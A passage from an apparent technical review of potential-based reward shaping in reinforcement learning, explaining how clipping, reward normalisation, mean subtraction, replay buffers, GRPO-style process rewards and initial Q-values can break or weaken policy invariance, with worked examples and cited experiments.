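The paper therefore claims no invariance for the clipped reward. It argues that the risk was small in practice because few turns had negative credit. The share was 0.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 3.3% to 5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers saw no agent exploit the loop. But in a WebShop test with a smaller model, the version without clipping performed best. Even that version lacks the 1999 guarantee, because its rewards add up to the final potential, which varies from episode to episode.

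### Keeping only positive progress

Some designers reward increases in potential but don't penalise decreases, so the bonus is max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)). The bicycle agent had a reward of this type. On any loop, the potential ends where it began, so the total gains G equal the total losses L. The total variation of the potential, which counts all changes as positive, is therefore G + L = 2G. The agent receives G with no deduction for L, so it receives half the total variation on each lap. The three-state loop has a total variation of 2.4, so the agent receives 1.2 per lap, six times as much as with clipping.

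Khabibullaev and Dandekar give this derivation and show that repeating a loop of L steps forever earns at most

½ × (total variation) / (1 − γ^L).

Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells in the grid takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around twice. Each round trip earns up to 0.118, so with γ = 0.99 the agent can collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by repeating it, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task.

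Giving a bonus only when the potential exceeds its previous maximum in the episode would stop the looping. The undiscounted bonuses would then add up to the highest potential reached minus the starting potential. An agent could still gain by visiting a high-potential state before a bad ending, so the bonus could change the optimal policy.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Deep reinforcement learning programs often divide rewards by an estimate of their spread, because learning rates that suit rewards of about 1 may fail with rewards of about 1,000. VecNormalize, a wrapper that does this, keeps a discounted sum of the rewards so far in each episode and divides each new reward by the running standard deviation of these sums. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, VecNormalize doesn't subtract the mean from rewards, but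 by default it clips the result to between −10 and 10. Gymnasium's NormalizeReward divides rewards in the same way but doesn't clip them.

Dividing by a fixed standard deviation would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. While the standard deviation drifts, the shaping rewards cancel only approximately. Suppose the agent arrives in a state with a potential of 6 when the divisor is 2 and leaves it one step later, when the divisor is 2.5. With γ = 0.9, arriving adds 0.9 × 6/2 = 2.7 and leaving subtracts 0.9 × 6/2.5 = 2.16, which leaves 0.54. Such large jumps are likely only early in training. If the estimate covers all experience so far, one more reward after a million steps hardly changes it.

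VecNormalize's clip can matter when rewards are rare. If an agent receives a reward of 1 after 10,000 steps without reward, the standard deviation is about 0.01, so the scaled reward is 100 and the clip cuts it to 10. Frequent shaping rewards make clipping less likely because they raise the standard deviation, but an unusually large shaping reward on the last step could still exceed the limit.

Both wrappers let programmers freeze the statistics, which makes the cancellation exact again as long as nothing is clipped. Programmers can also normalise the task reward first and then add the shaping reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately, and normalising them separately if their relative size matters. Dividing the two rewards by different constants preserves invariance, since F/σ is the shaping reward for the potential Φ/σ, but it changes how strongly the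 shaping guides the agent.

### Subtracting a mean

Subtracting the average reward from every reward seems harmless, because it shifts all rewards equally. In a task that never ends, it is. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), because

γ × c/(γ − 1) − c/(γ − 1) = c.

Subtracting a mean of 0.1 from each reward with γ = 0.99 amounts to giving every state a potential of 10. If episodes can end, the terminal potential has to be zero, so the last step should subtract 10. Subtracting only 0.1 there in effect gives terminal states a potential of 10 too. This leaves a residual of 10γ^N in the return after N steps, which favours short episodes.

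For example, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 on step 50 or fall into a pit on step 1. The task returns are 0.61 and 0. Subtracting 0.1 on every step lowers them to −3.34 and −0.1, so the agent chooses the pit. Subtracting 10 instead of 0.1 on the last step makes the returns −9.39 and −10, so the goal is again better by 0.61.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that shifting all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. A negative shift makes the initial values too optimistic, so the agent tries actions it has not explored. A positive shift makes them pessimistic, which helps an agent that learns only from recorded data avoid overestimating actions that the data do not cover. Müller and Kudenko object that the method does not require the potential to be zero at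 terminal states, so the same shift on every step can change the optimal policy when episodes end in terminal states.

### Old shaping rewards in a replay buffer

Off-policy learners such as DQN store past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. If the potential changes during training, for instance because it is learned from data, the buffer contains shaping rewards computed from several versions of the potential.

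In the running example, γ = 0.9, B has a potential of 4, C has a potential of 6, and the goal beyond C gives a reward of 10. The buffer holds a step from B to C with a shaping reward of 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4. If the program raises the potential of C to 9, the shaped value of C falls to 10 − 9 = 1. The old step then has a target of 1.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.3, while the correct target is 5. If B also has an exit worth 8, whose shaped value is 4, the learner ranks the exit above the step to C until new data replaces or outweighs the old.

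Programs can avoid this mismatch by storing the task reward and both states, then recomputing the shaping reward each time they reuse a step, with both potentials taken from the current version. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only the next state's potential and leaving the starting state's old potential in the stored reward, because the terms then no longer cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* recomputes the stored rewards after each update of its learned potential, but Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description whether it updates both terms.

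Recomputing both terms turns the buffer into data for ordinary shaping with the current potential. But the learner's values still reflect the previous potential and must be corrected after every revision. A tabular learner can do this immediately by adding the state's old potential minus its new one to each Q-value, while a neural network has to learn the change. Keeping the original shaping rewards preserves an accurate record of what the agent received, but leaves rewards from different versions of the potential mixed in the buffer.

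Bahrpeyma proposes revising the potential only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time. This reduces the mismatch but wastes data, and Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of the options. Learners that discard their data after each update, such as PPO, keep no old rewards, but their critics still have to follow a changing potential.

### Process rewards for language models

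Language models learning to reason usually receive a reward only for the final answer. Process rewards add feedback on the earlier steps. Several recent methods compute process rewards as changes in potential, where the state is the text so far and the potential estimates the probability of a correct answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states a version that preserves the optimal actions. In this version, the potential can depend on everything before the current turn, the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the task, and the potential after the last turn is zero.

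The training algorithm can still prevent the cancellation. Many of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If GRPO compares whole answers by their total reward, correct shaping has no effect. All the answers start from the same prompt, so shaping changes every total by the same −Φ(s₀), which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Any effect on the comparison must come from a residual, which is the difference between an answer's summed shaping terms and −Φ(s₀).

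GRPO can turn a tiny leftover shaping reward into a large advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group has four wrong answers, one with a leftover shaping reward of 0.01 and three with 0, the first gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. They would get the same advantages if only the first answer were correct and there were no shaping reward. Reducing the weight of the shaping reward does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

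A filter meant to remove such groups can fail for the same reason. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all have the same score, because these groups provide no comparison, and samples new ones. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) examines implementations that let programmers choose which score the filter compares. A filter that compares task rewards discards the four wrong answers, but one that compares shaped scores keeps them because of the 0.01 difference.

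#### Normalising each step separately

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that dense prediction rewards cause GRPO-trained agents to collapse. It describes a program that normalises rewards step by step. With four episodes of about 50 steps, the program pools up to 200 step rewards and gives each step an advantage based only on its own reward. Because the program never uses the episode's sum, the cancellation of shaping rewards in that sum has no effect on the advantages. When no episode succeeds, the changes in potential can dominate the pool, and the program scales them up whatever their original size. Advantages in a pool of 200 can reach at most about 14, and the measured ones reached 5 to 9 in either direction.

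Normalising individual rewards is less harmful if the learner then sums the normalised rewards that follow each decision. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that does this for conversations with a fixed number of turns. Because the number of turns is fixed, subtracting the mean shifts all returns from a given turn onward by the same amount. The update follows the direction of the ordinary policy gradient, with an error inversely proportional to the group size. If conversations differ in length, however, subtracting a positive mean penalises every additional turn.

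#### Crediting each step only with its own reward

The shaping rewards also cancel only if the learner counts later penalties against earlier decisions. If it credits a decision with only the next shaping reward, the potential of the next state does not cancel, and the learner favours steps that lead to high-potential states regardless of what follows.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives each segment of a model's reasoning this kind of credit. A segment's advantage is the reward for the final answer plus 0.3 times the segment's own shaping reward. *SHAPE* estimates the potential by making the model answer immediately, usually within 16 tokens, and measuring how often it is right. The method can therefore favour segments that make an immediate answer possible over segments that prepare a longer but more reliable argument.

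Ai and colleagues also lower the discount factor in the shaping reward from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.8 earns a shaping reward of nearly 0.3 if it is very short, but only 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 if it is long. They acknowledge that this changes the original policy, and they intend it to, because they want shorter reasoning. With one 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 54.7%, compared with 52.1% for GRPO, and the average answer was about 32% shorter.

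Ai and colleagues' criticism of an earlier method, MRT, also depends on how the learner uses the bonuses. MRT gives each segment a bonus proportional to the final outcome minus the potential at the start of the segment. They argue that a model could increase its total bonus by deliberately entering low-potential states and then recovering. This would be true if the learner added up the bonuses as rewards. If it uses each bonus only as that segment's advantage, the subtracted potential is the same whichever segment the model writes next, so on average it does not change the direction of the update.

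#### Rewards for steps in a formal proof

Any list of rewards can be written as differences in potential after the fact, so that form alone does not guarantee policy invariance. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train a model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks each proof automatically. Every step of a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

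In an appendix, Kim and Yun set the potential at the end of a proof to zero and work backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the differences match the scores. A valid 5-step proof then starts at a potential of −5, while a valid 10-step proof of the same theorem starts at −10. The same starting state therefore has two potentials, which the policy invariance theorem does not allow. A learner that added up the scores would prefer the longer proof.

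Kim and Yun do not claim a formal optimality guarantee and offer the potential only as an interpretation. Their training program subtracts the group's average success rate from each step's score and adds the result to the advantage of that step's first token, without adding up the scores of later steps. When they tried adding up the rewards instead, training was less stable. With 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 55.3% of MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, compared with 57.1% for the original method.

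### Testing an implementation by logging the residual

Programmers can find many of these errors by measuring D, the discounted sum of an episode's shaping rewards plus the starting potential Φ(s₀). To measure the sum, they set all task rewards to zero, let the agent act at random, and add up the rewards that reach the learner after all processing, using the learner's discount factor.

Two adjustments prevent false alarms. If the program divides rewards by a standard deviation, the programmer should freeze the divisor and multiply the recorded rewards by it. If the learner bootstraps at a time limit, the programmer should subtract γ^N Φ(s_N) from D in truncated episodes, because the learner's value estimate accounts for that term. If everything works, D is then zero in every episode, apart from rounding errors. If it is not, its pattern points to the cause:

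| Pattern in D | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Equals γ^N times the potential of the last state | The program did not set the terminal potential to zero |
| Is wrong only in truncated episodes | The potential does not match the learner's treatment of the time limit, or the program used the first state of the next episode |
| Grows with length, and faster in states with high potential | The discount factors differ |
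| Depends only on length | The program adds or subtracts a constant on every step |
| Grows with each lap of a loop | The program clips rewards or leaves out penalties |
| Changes when the program processes the same episode again later | The divisor or the potential has changed |

Discounting limits growth with episode length, so the pattern is easiest to see in episodes shorter than 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the potentials are negative, a mismatch in the discount factors changes D in the opposite direction.

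Random behaviour may never trigger some errors, so it helps to also script episodes that reach each type of ending, run into the time limit or repeat a loop. For the clipped three-state loop at the start of this section, with γ = 0.99, D is 0.20 after one lap, 0.39 after two and 0.57 after three. Comparing VecNormalize's processed rewards with those from its *get_original_reward* function also shows when clipping occurred.

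*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar check during training. It compares the sum of each episode's clipped rewards with the sum without clipping, and counts how often the agent breaks and repairs the same condition. Khabibullaev and Dandekar logged undiscounted shaping sums. In episodes that ran out of time, these were 11.0 to 11.5 with the positive-only bonus and 2.05 to 2.50 with correct shaping based on the same distance. Undiscounted sums do not cancel even when the shaping is correct, so the test should use discounted ones.

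Logging rewards during play does not detect errors that arise later, in the replay buffer or when advantages are calculated. To test the buffer, the programmer can change the potential, retrieve every step of an old episode, and compute D from the rewards the learner would now use and the current starting potential. To test GRPO, the programmer can use a group of wrong answers to the same prompt. If the program compares total rewards and the shaping is correct, every answer should have an advantage of zero.

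## Limited training: starting values, offsets and misleading steps

Even if a program avoids all the errors described so far, so that the shaped task has the right optimal policies, training may end long before the agent finds one of them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. For agents that store their Q-values in a table, the effect of shaping depends heavily on the initial Q-values.

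### What the agent learns from a first visit

After each step, Q-learning moves the Q-value of the chosen action part of the way towards the target R′ + γ max Q(s′, a′), where R′ is the task reward plus the shaping reward. The learning rate α sets how far it moves. Early in training, every Q-value still has its initial value Q₀, so the first visit changes it by

α[R′ + γQ₀ − Q₀] = α[R′ − (1 − γ)Q₀].

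Müller and Kudenko show that, after a first visit, an action has a higher estimated value than the untried actions in the same state only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The shaped reward should therefore be above this threshold for steps to a higher potential, below it for steps to a lower potential, and no higher than it for staying put.

In the running example, γ is 0.9 and the potentials of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 6. From B, moving on to C earns a shaping reward of 1.4, and moving back to A earns 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2. Neither step earns a task reward.

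| Initial Q-value | Threshold | Q-value of moving to C | Q-value of moving back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | falls | falls |
| 0 | 0 | rises | falls |
| −30 | −3 | rises | rises |

If the initial value is 20, every action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent tries them all, often several times. If it is −30, every action looks better once tried, so the agent keeps repeating the first one it tried. The shaping guides the agent only when the threshold lies between the two rewards.

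The condition applies only to first visits, when the next state's values are also still at Q₀. With enough training, experience overrides the initial values.

### Why the ideal potential can fail to guide

With the optimal value function V* as the potential, optimal actions earn exactly zero and all others earn less, as explained earlier. It's hard to imagine a better guide, yet Müller and Kudenko show that it can be useless. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal. They trained it for 100,000 steps with each of four initial Q-values:

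| Initial Q-value | First try of an optimal action | First try of a wrong action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls | falls | did not converge |
| 0 | stays the same | falls | converged fast, but took long to become stable |
| −0.01 | rises | falls | converged fast and became stable |
| −1 | rises | rises in most of the grid | did not converge |

The paper prints the third value as 0.01, but it describes the value as pessimistic, and its argument requires a number just below zero.

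The failure at 1 occurs because the values fall slowly. This calculation assumes γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the later grid experiments. If all values fall together, each update multiplies the value of an optimal action by 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995, so it takes about 139 updates to halve. With 625 cells and four moves in each, halving the whole table would take roughly 350,000 updates.

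With a starting value of −1, the threshold is −0.05. Wrong steps far from the goal carry a smaller penalty than that, because V* is small there. If the goal reward is 1, a wrong step taken 40 moves from the goal earns about −0.013. The agent therefore settles on wrong steps as readily as on right ones, except within about 14 moves of the goal. With a starting value of 0, an optimal action the agent has already tried is tied with the untried ones. This matters mostly in cells that the agent enters by a random move, where it has tried few actions.

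Even a perfect potential may also fail to help a non-tabular learner. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), PPO agents in a simulated trading game earned an average of 1.57 more when the game's exact optimal values were used as the shaping potential, but the 95% interval over five pairs of runs was −5.00 to 8.14, which includes zero.

### Adding a constant to the potential

The designer can match the initial Q-values and the potential by adjusting either one. Suppose the designer adds a constant c to the potential of every nonterminal state. The reward then falls by (1 − γ)c on each ordinary step and by c on the last step. The discounted sum of these changes is −c for an episode of any length, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but the reward on every ordinary step has moved relative to the threshold.

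Müller and Kudenko write the shifted potential as

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1),

which raises the shaped reward of every ordinary step by b. Let r be the task reward for an ordinary step. They choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

The condition r + F + b > (1 − γ)Q₀ then reduces to F > 0, where F is the shaping reward from the original potential. The initial values and the task reward no longer matter for ordinary steps.

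For example, suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ = 0.95 and the initial values are zero. Then b is 1, and the designer has to lower every potential by 20. This adds 1 to the reward at each step and cancels the −1, so an action looks good exactly when the original shaping reward is positive.

The price comes at terminal states. Their potential has to stay at zero, so the last step receives an extra

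Q₀ − r/(1 − γ),

which is 20 in this example. If the original potentials lie between 0 and 1, any ending earns between 18 and 19, whether the agent has reached the goal or fallen into a pit. If each step pays 1 instead, any ending costs an extra 20, including a successful one. The agent may therefore rush to the first ending it finds, or avoid all endings.

Müller and Kudenko apply the threshold (1 − γ)Q₀ to last steps as well. But no value follows a terminal state, so the learner compares the last reward with Q₀ itself, which cancels the Q₀ in the extra reward. The remaining term is −r/(1 − γ), which is zero if ordinary steps give no reward. In a task whose only reward is at the goal, correcting for the initial values therefore leaves no net offset on the last step.

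Rescaling the potential cannot replace the offset. With initial values of zero and no reward for ordinary steps, reaching the goal looks good on a first visit only if the preceding state's potential is below the goal reward, and ending the episode any other way looks bad only if that potential is positive. The potential must therefore stay between zero and the goal reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* follows this rule by keeping its learned potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

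### Correct steps that earn a penalty

Even with the right offset, small steps of progress can earn a penalty, as in the earlier example of a rise from 10 to 10.05. A step that raises a positive potential by δ earns

γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s) = γδ − (1 − γ)Φ(s).

The shaping reward is negative whenever δ is smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. On a 25-by-25 grid, the shortest path takes 48 moves. If the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 along that path and γ is 0.95, the first 19 moves earn a positive shaping reward and the 20th earns zero. The next 27 earn a negative one, even though they are all correct.

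Grześ and Kudenko (2009), in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this problem. Grześ's 2010 thesis works through a row of states in which the goal is 16 steps from the start and γ is 0.9. The positive potential counts the steps completed, and the negative one is minus the number of steps left:

| Steps completed | Positive potential: step forward | Undoing that step | Negative potential: step forward | Undoing that step |
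|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.9 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 15 | −0.6 | −2.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

With the positive potential, correct steps earn a penalty near the goal, while with the negative potential, wrong steps earn a bonus far from the goal, as does standing still. (Müller and Kudenko's text mistakenly swaps these locations, although their inequality for positive potentials agrees with the table.) Within any one state, stepping forward still earns more than stepping back. But the agent can still be misled, because it compares each action it has tried with untried actions, which still have their initial value.

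Grześ tested both potentials with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, starting from Q-values of zero. In a chain of states with γ = 0.95 and a reward of −1 per step, the negative potential worked well on short chains. With 40 states, the agent did well at first but began to wander after about 200 episodes. On longer chains, learning did not converge. The formula predicts a limit near 40 states, because a step away from the goal has a positive total reward once the agent is more than 39 steps from it. When the only reward is at the goal, the predicted limit drops to 19 steps. In that setting, the agent managed a chain of 16 states, though more slowly than without shaping, and could not reach the goal in reasonable time with 32.

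The positive potential caused a milder problem. On a chain of 128 states with a reward at the goal, it helped greatly in the first episodes, when the unshaped agent was still moving at random. But later the shaped agent took significantly longer to reach the goal than the unshaped one.

#### A potential that grows exponentially

The penalty arises because the required rise is a fixed percentage of the current potential, while the actual rise is a fixed amount. Müller and Kudenko therefore raise a base number to the power of the original potential. If a step raises the original potential by δ, the new shaping reward is

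base^Φ(s) × (γ × base^δ − 1).

The sign of the shaping reward no longer depends on where the agent is. A step forward earns a positive reward if base^δ exceeds 1/γ, and a step back always earns a negative one. They used a base of 32, so each move on the 48-move path multiplies the potential by 32^(1/48) ≈ 1.075, which is more than the required 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053. Dividing the potential by a constant does not change the signs, so the designer can still keep the potential below the goal reward.

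Grześ had proposed a similar remedy, a potential that shrinks by a factor κ with each step of distance from the goal. The shaping reward has the correct sign if κ is at most γ. With κ equal to γ, the potential has the shape of V* in a task with a single goal reward, and correct steps earn a shaping reward of zero. A smaller κ makes this reward slightly positive, which breaks the tie that slowed the agent with initial values of zero.

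In a task with continuous states, some improvements will be too small for the remedy to work, whatever base is chosen. The remedy also makes the rewards at the start of a path tiny. If the potential on the 48-move path has a maximum of 1, the first move earns only about 0.0007. That is enough for a table, where any difference decides which action is best, but only if the offset is exactly right.

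### Tests of the offset

Müller and Kudenko tested the offset on a grid, using an exponential potential based on the exact distance to the goal. Q-learning agents took a random action 5% of the time, and episodes stopped after 250 steps. The agent earned 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere in one version of the task, and lost 1 on every step in the other. For each version, they combined initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1 with several values of b, and trained five agents per combination for 250,000 steps.

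With the goal reward, only the agents whose b matched the formula (−0.05, 0 and 0.05) learned the optimal policy, and they learned it quickly. A mismatch of a few hundredths was therefore enough to prevent agents from learning the optimal policy, even though the potential gave exactly the right guidance.

With a penalty per step, the matching b was again the only one that led to the optimal policy, but some of its runs converged very quickly and others not at all. The offset here is about −20, and the program set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at the goal. An agent that ran out of time therefore received a large bonus wherever it was. Some agents returned to that place in later episodes and oscillated around it. Müller and Kudenko expect that random moves would eventually lead these agents to the goal, and that longer episodes would make this more likely. Some agents with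 the wrong b had begun to improve by the end, because a penalty on every step makes initial values too optimistic, which leads to more systematic exploration.

The formula also predicted the direction of the effect with DQN's neural network. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole was. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster and better than unshaped ones, while those with a positive b dropped the pole almost at once. A positive b lowers all potentials and so adds a bonus for ending the episode. (The published short version by Müller and Kudenko gives the opposite signs, which do not fit the theory.)

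In Mountain Car, the valley task mentioned earlier, the potential was the car's speed. Of the values of b tested, only 0 and 1 reliably led to a solution, and 1, which offsets the cost of each step, gave the best policies. None of these agents got stuck the way the grid agents did. An untrained network has no single initial Q-value, but the initial values in these networks mostly lay between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, values in that range change the ideal b by at most 0.01, so it depended far more on the reward per step.

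### When the potential points the wrong way

The potential was accurate in all of the grid tests above. Grześ also tested potentials based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which can lead the agent into dead ends in mazes. The tests multiplied the shaping reward by factors from 0.1 to 10,000, with γ = 1 and a penalty per step. On a chain of 64 states, where the distance is nearly exact, larger factors sped up learning until the benefit levelled off, and even 10,000 did no harm. In a maze of 625 cells, a factor of 2 worked best. In a maze of 3,456 cells with long dead ends, a factor of 10,000 kept the agent from reaching the goal in reasonable time.

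Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and initial Q-values explains the last result. A large factor gives the cells in a dead end much higher starting values than the cells on the way out. The agent keeps returning to the dead end until those values fall.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* measures the harm from misdirected shaping on a simulated robot that opens a door. The program learned its potential from comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers controlled how many were correct. With fewer than half correct, agents tended to do worse than unshaped ones early in training. Even when every comparison was wrong, they learned the task and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. The paper suggests that even misdirected shaping may have made exploration more efficient. The agents used a neural network, so the result may not hold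 for agents that store values in a table.

### Proved results about learning speed

Wiewiora warns, based on earlier work, that if initial Q-values are below the optimal values, an agent may need exponentially many steps in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In deterministic tasks, optimistic initial values reduce this to a polynomial number. Müller and Kudenko's offset carries the opposite risk, because it makes the agent commit to an action after one good result. This is fast if the potential is right, but if it is wrong, the agent can correct its choice only through random moves.

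Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit of shaping through the "reward horizon", the number of steps H an agent must look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards. In every state that an optimal policy visits, solving the task for just H steps must be enough to identify the best action. The difference between the best H-step policy and the alternatives must also be large enough, relative to the noise in their returns, for the agent to detect it in a reasonable number of trials.

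They then construct an algorithm that uses the horizon. In each new state, it tries every H-step policy often enough to compare them, fixes the best first action and moves on. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H and less than quadratically with the number of states that matter for near-optimal behaviour, but does not depend on the total number of states. Good shaping can shorten the horizon from 5 to 1, which, with four deterministic actions, reduces the number of sequences to compare in each state from 1,024 to four.

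The proof does not cover Q-learning. With V* as the potential, the 25-by-25 grid has a reward horizon of 1, since a single reward identifies each optimal action. Laud and DeJong's algorithm would try all the actions in a cell and pick the best. Q-learning does not compare actions this way, so with initial values of 1 or −1 it did not converge in 100,000 steps.

Laud and DeJong report one experiment with Q-learning, in which a simulated two-legged robot had about 30 actions per episode to walk as far as possible. They delivered the same average shaping reward after every action, every 5 actions or every 15. The robot first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, and after 7,000 without shaping. Prompt feedback sped up learning, but the paper does not describe the shaping reward as potential-based.

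*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with an optimal policy. The agent has a rough estimate of V* and a factor β such that β times the estimate is never below V*. It uses the estimate to scale its bonuses for trying unfamiliar actions and to cap its own value estimates, but does not add the estimate to its rewards as a potential.

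The cap lets the agent rule out parts of the task. Suppose a state is worth 1, and a wrong turn with no reward leads to a state with an estimate of 0.3. If β is 1.5, the wrong turn can be worth at most 0.45, so the agent soon stops taking it. It then also stops visiting every state it can reach only through such turns. If β is 4, the limit is 1.2 and rules out nothing. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the main term of the bound is

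H × β × (largest estimate) × √(n × A × T),

where H is the length of an episode, A the number of actions, T the number of episodes and n the number of states the estimate cannot rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and can rule out half the states, this term falls by about 30%. A second term grows only with the logarithm of T, but it can be large if the wrong turns are only slightly worse than the right ones. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) proves a related bound for a learner with both a lower and an upper limit on every optimal Q-value.

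In simulations, Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors. The agent gained most in a corridor where it started in the middle and could ignore one side, and less in a corridor that led only towards the goal, where there was little to rule out. Poor estimates slowed learning much more in the corridors than on an open grid, where the agent could reach the goal by many other paths.

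## Function approximation: what the critic has to learn

A table stores a separate value for every state, so a tabular learner can lower each value by exactly Φ(s). Most modern agents instead use function approximation, where a formula or neural network with adjustable weights computes the values of all states. Changing a weight to correct one state's value also changes the values of other states, and there may be no setting of the weights that gets every value right. Shaping changes the function the critic has to fit from V to V − Φ, which may be easier or harder to represent.

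Suppose a corridor has six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with a door between positions 2 and 3. The critic can only draw a straight line through the values, and it visits all positions equally often. The table compares the true gain from crossing the door with the critic's estimate, after adding the potential back:

| True values | Potential | True gain | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | none | 6 | 2.3 |
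| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 5 beyond the door | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 beyond the door | 1 | 4.7 |

If the true values jump at the door, the potential accounts for the jump and the critic only has to fit a straight line, but if they don't, the potential adds a jump that the critic cannot fit. A straight-line potential would not change the best fit, because the critic could subtract it exactly.

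### With exact values, shaping is a baseline

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights of the policy directly. After the agent takes action a in state s, they make that action more likely in proportion to its value. The expected update is the average over states and actions of

∇log π(a|s) × Q(s, a),

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Shaping replaces Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) − Φ(s). In every state, the extra term averages to zero:

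Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A quantity that depends only on the state and is subtracted in this way is called a baseline. Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping is equivalent to using Φ as a baseline. For episodes of finite length, their proof requires a potential of zero at the last state.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the same argument to language models. It takes a model trained on demonstrations and treats the model's log-probability for each token as a shaped reward. The sum of these rewards from any token onward differs from the sum of the underlying rewards only by an amount that depends on the text before that token, so both give the same expected gradient.

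A baseline does change how much individual updates vary. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely actions with Q-values of 10 and 8, and one weight raises the probability of the better action at the expense of the other. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the other:

| Potential of the state | Update after the better action | Update after the other | Average |
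|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −6 | 8 | −7 | 0.5 |

A potential of 6 reduces the variance of the updates to a ninth, while a potential of −6 nearly triples it. Canonaco and colleagues argue that a good potential therefore reduces the experience an agent needs, and that designers can get one from a simplified version of the task instead of the agent's own data. But many policy-gradient methods already subtract a learned critic, which leaves less variance for the potential to remove.

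### With a learned critic, the potential becomes part of it

Critics usually learn from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current one. Let f(s) be the output of a critic trained on shaped rewards. Its temporal-difference error is

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γf(s′) − f(s) = R + γ[f(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [f(s) + Φ(s)].

The right-hand side is the error of an unshaped learner whose critic is f(s) + Φ(s). In the running example, B has a potential of 4, C has a potential of 6, and γ = 0.9. Suppose an inaccurate critic gives 3 for B and 5 for C. The shaped error for the step from B to C is 1.4 + 4.5 − 3 = 2.9. An unshaped critic that gives 7 for B and 11 for C has the same error, 9.9 − 7 = 2.9. Khabibullaev and Dandekar state this identity for the case where the shaped critic equals the unshaped one minus Φ.

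If the two learners start with the same weights and the same random numbers, they make the same updates and take the same actions throughout training. Each update to the critic's weights is the temporal-difference error times the gradient of the critic's output, and f + Φ has the same gradient as f because Φ contains no trainable weights. The learners also stay identical with DQN, because adding Φ(s′) to every Q-value in the next state raises the largest one by Φ(s′).

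This extends part of Wiewiora's result from tables to networks. Adding Φ to a table's starting values has the same effect as adding a fixed Φ to its output throughout training, but in a network the two differ. A network pretrained to output Φ may stop doing so as soon as its weights change, whereas shaping keeps Φ outside the network, where training cannot alter it. Bahrpeyma therefore has good reason to warn against treating shaping as equivalent to initialisation when the learner uses a neural network. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help agents with a restricted representation of the state, because the potential can be any function of the state, but left the analysis to future work.

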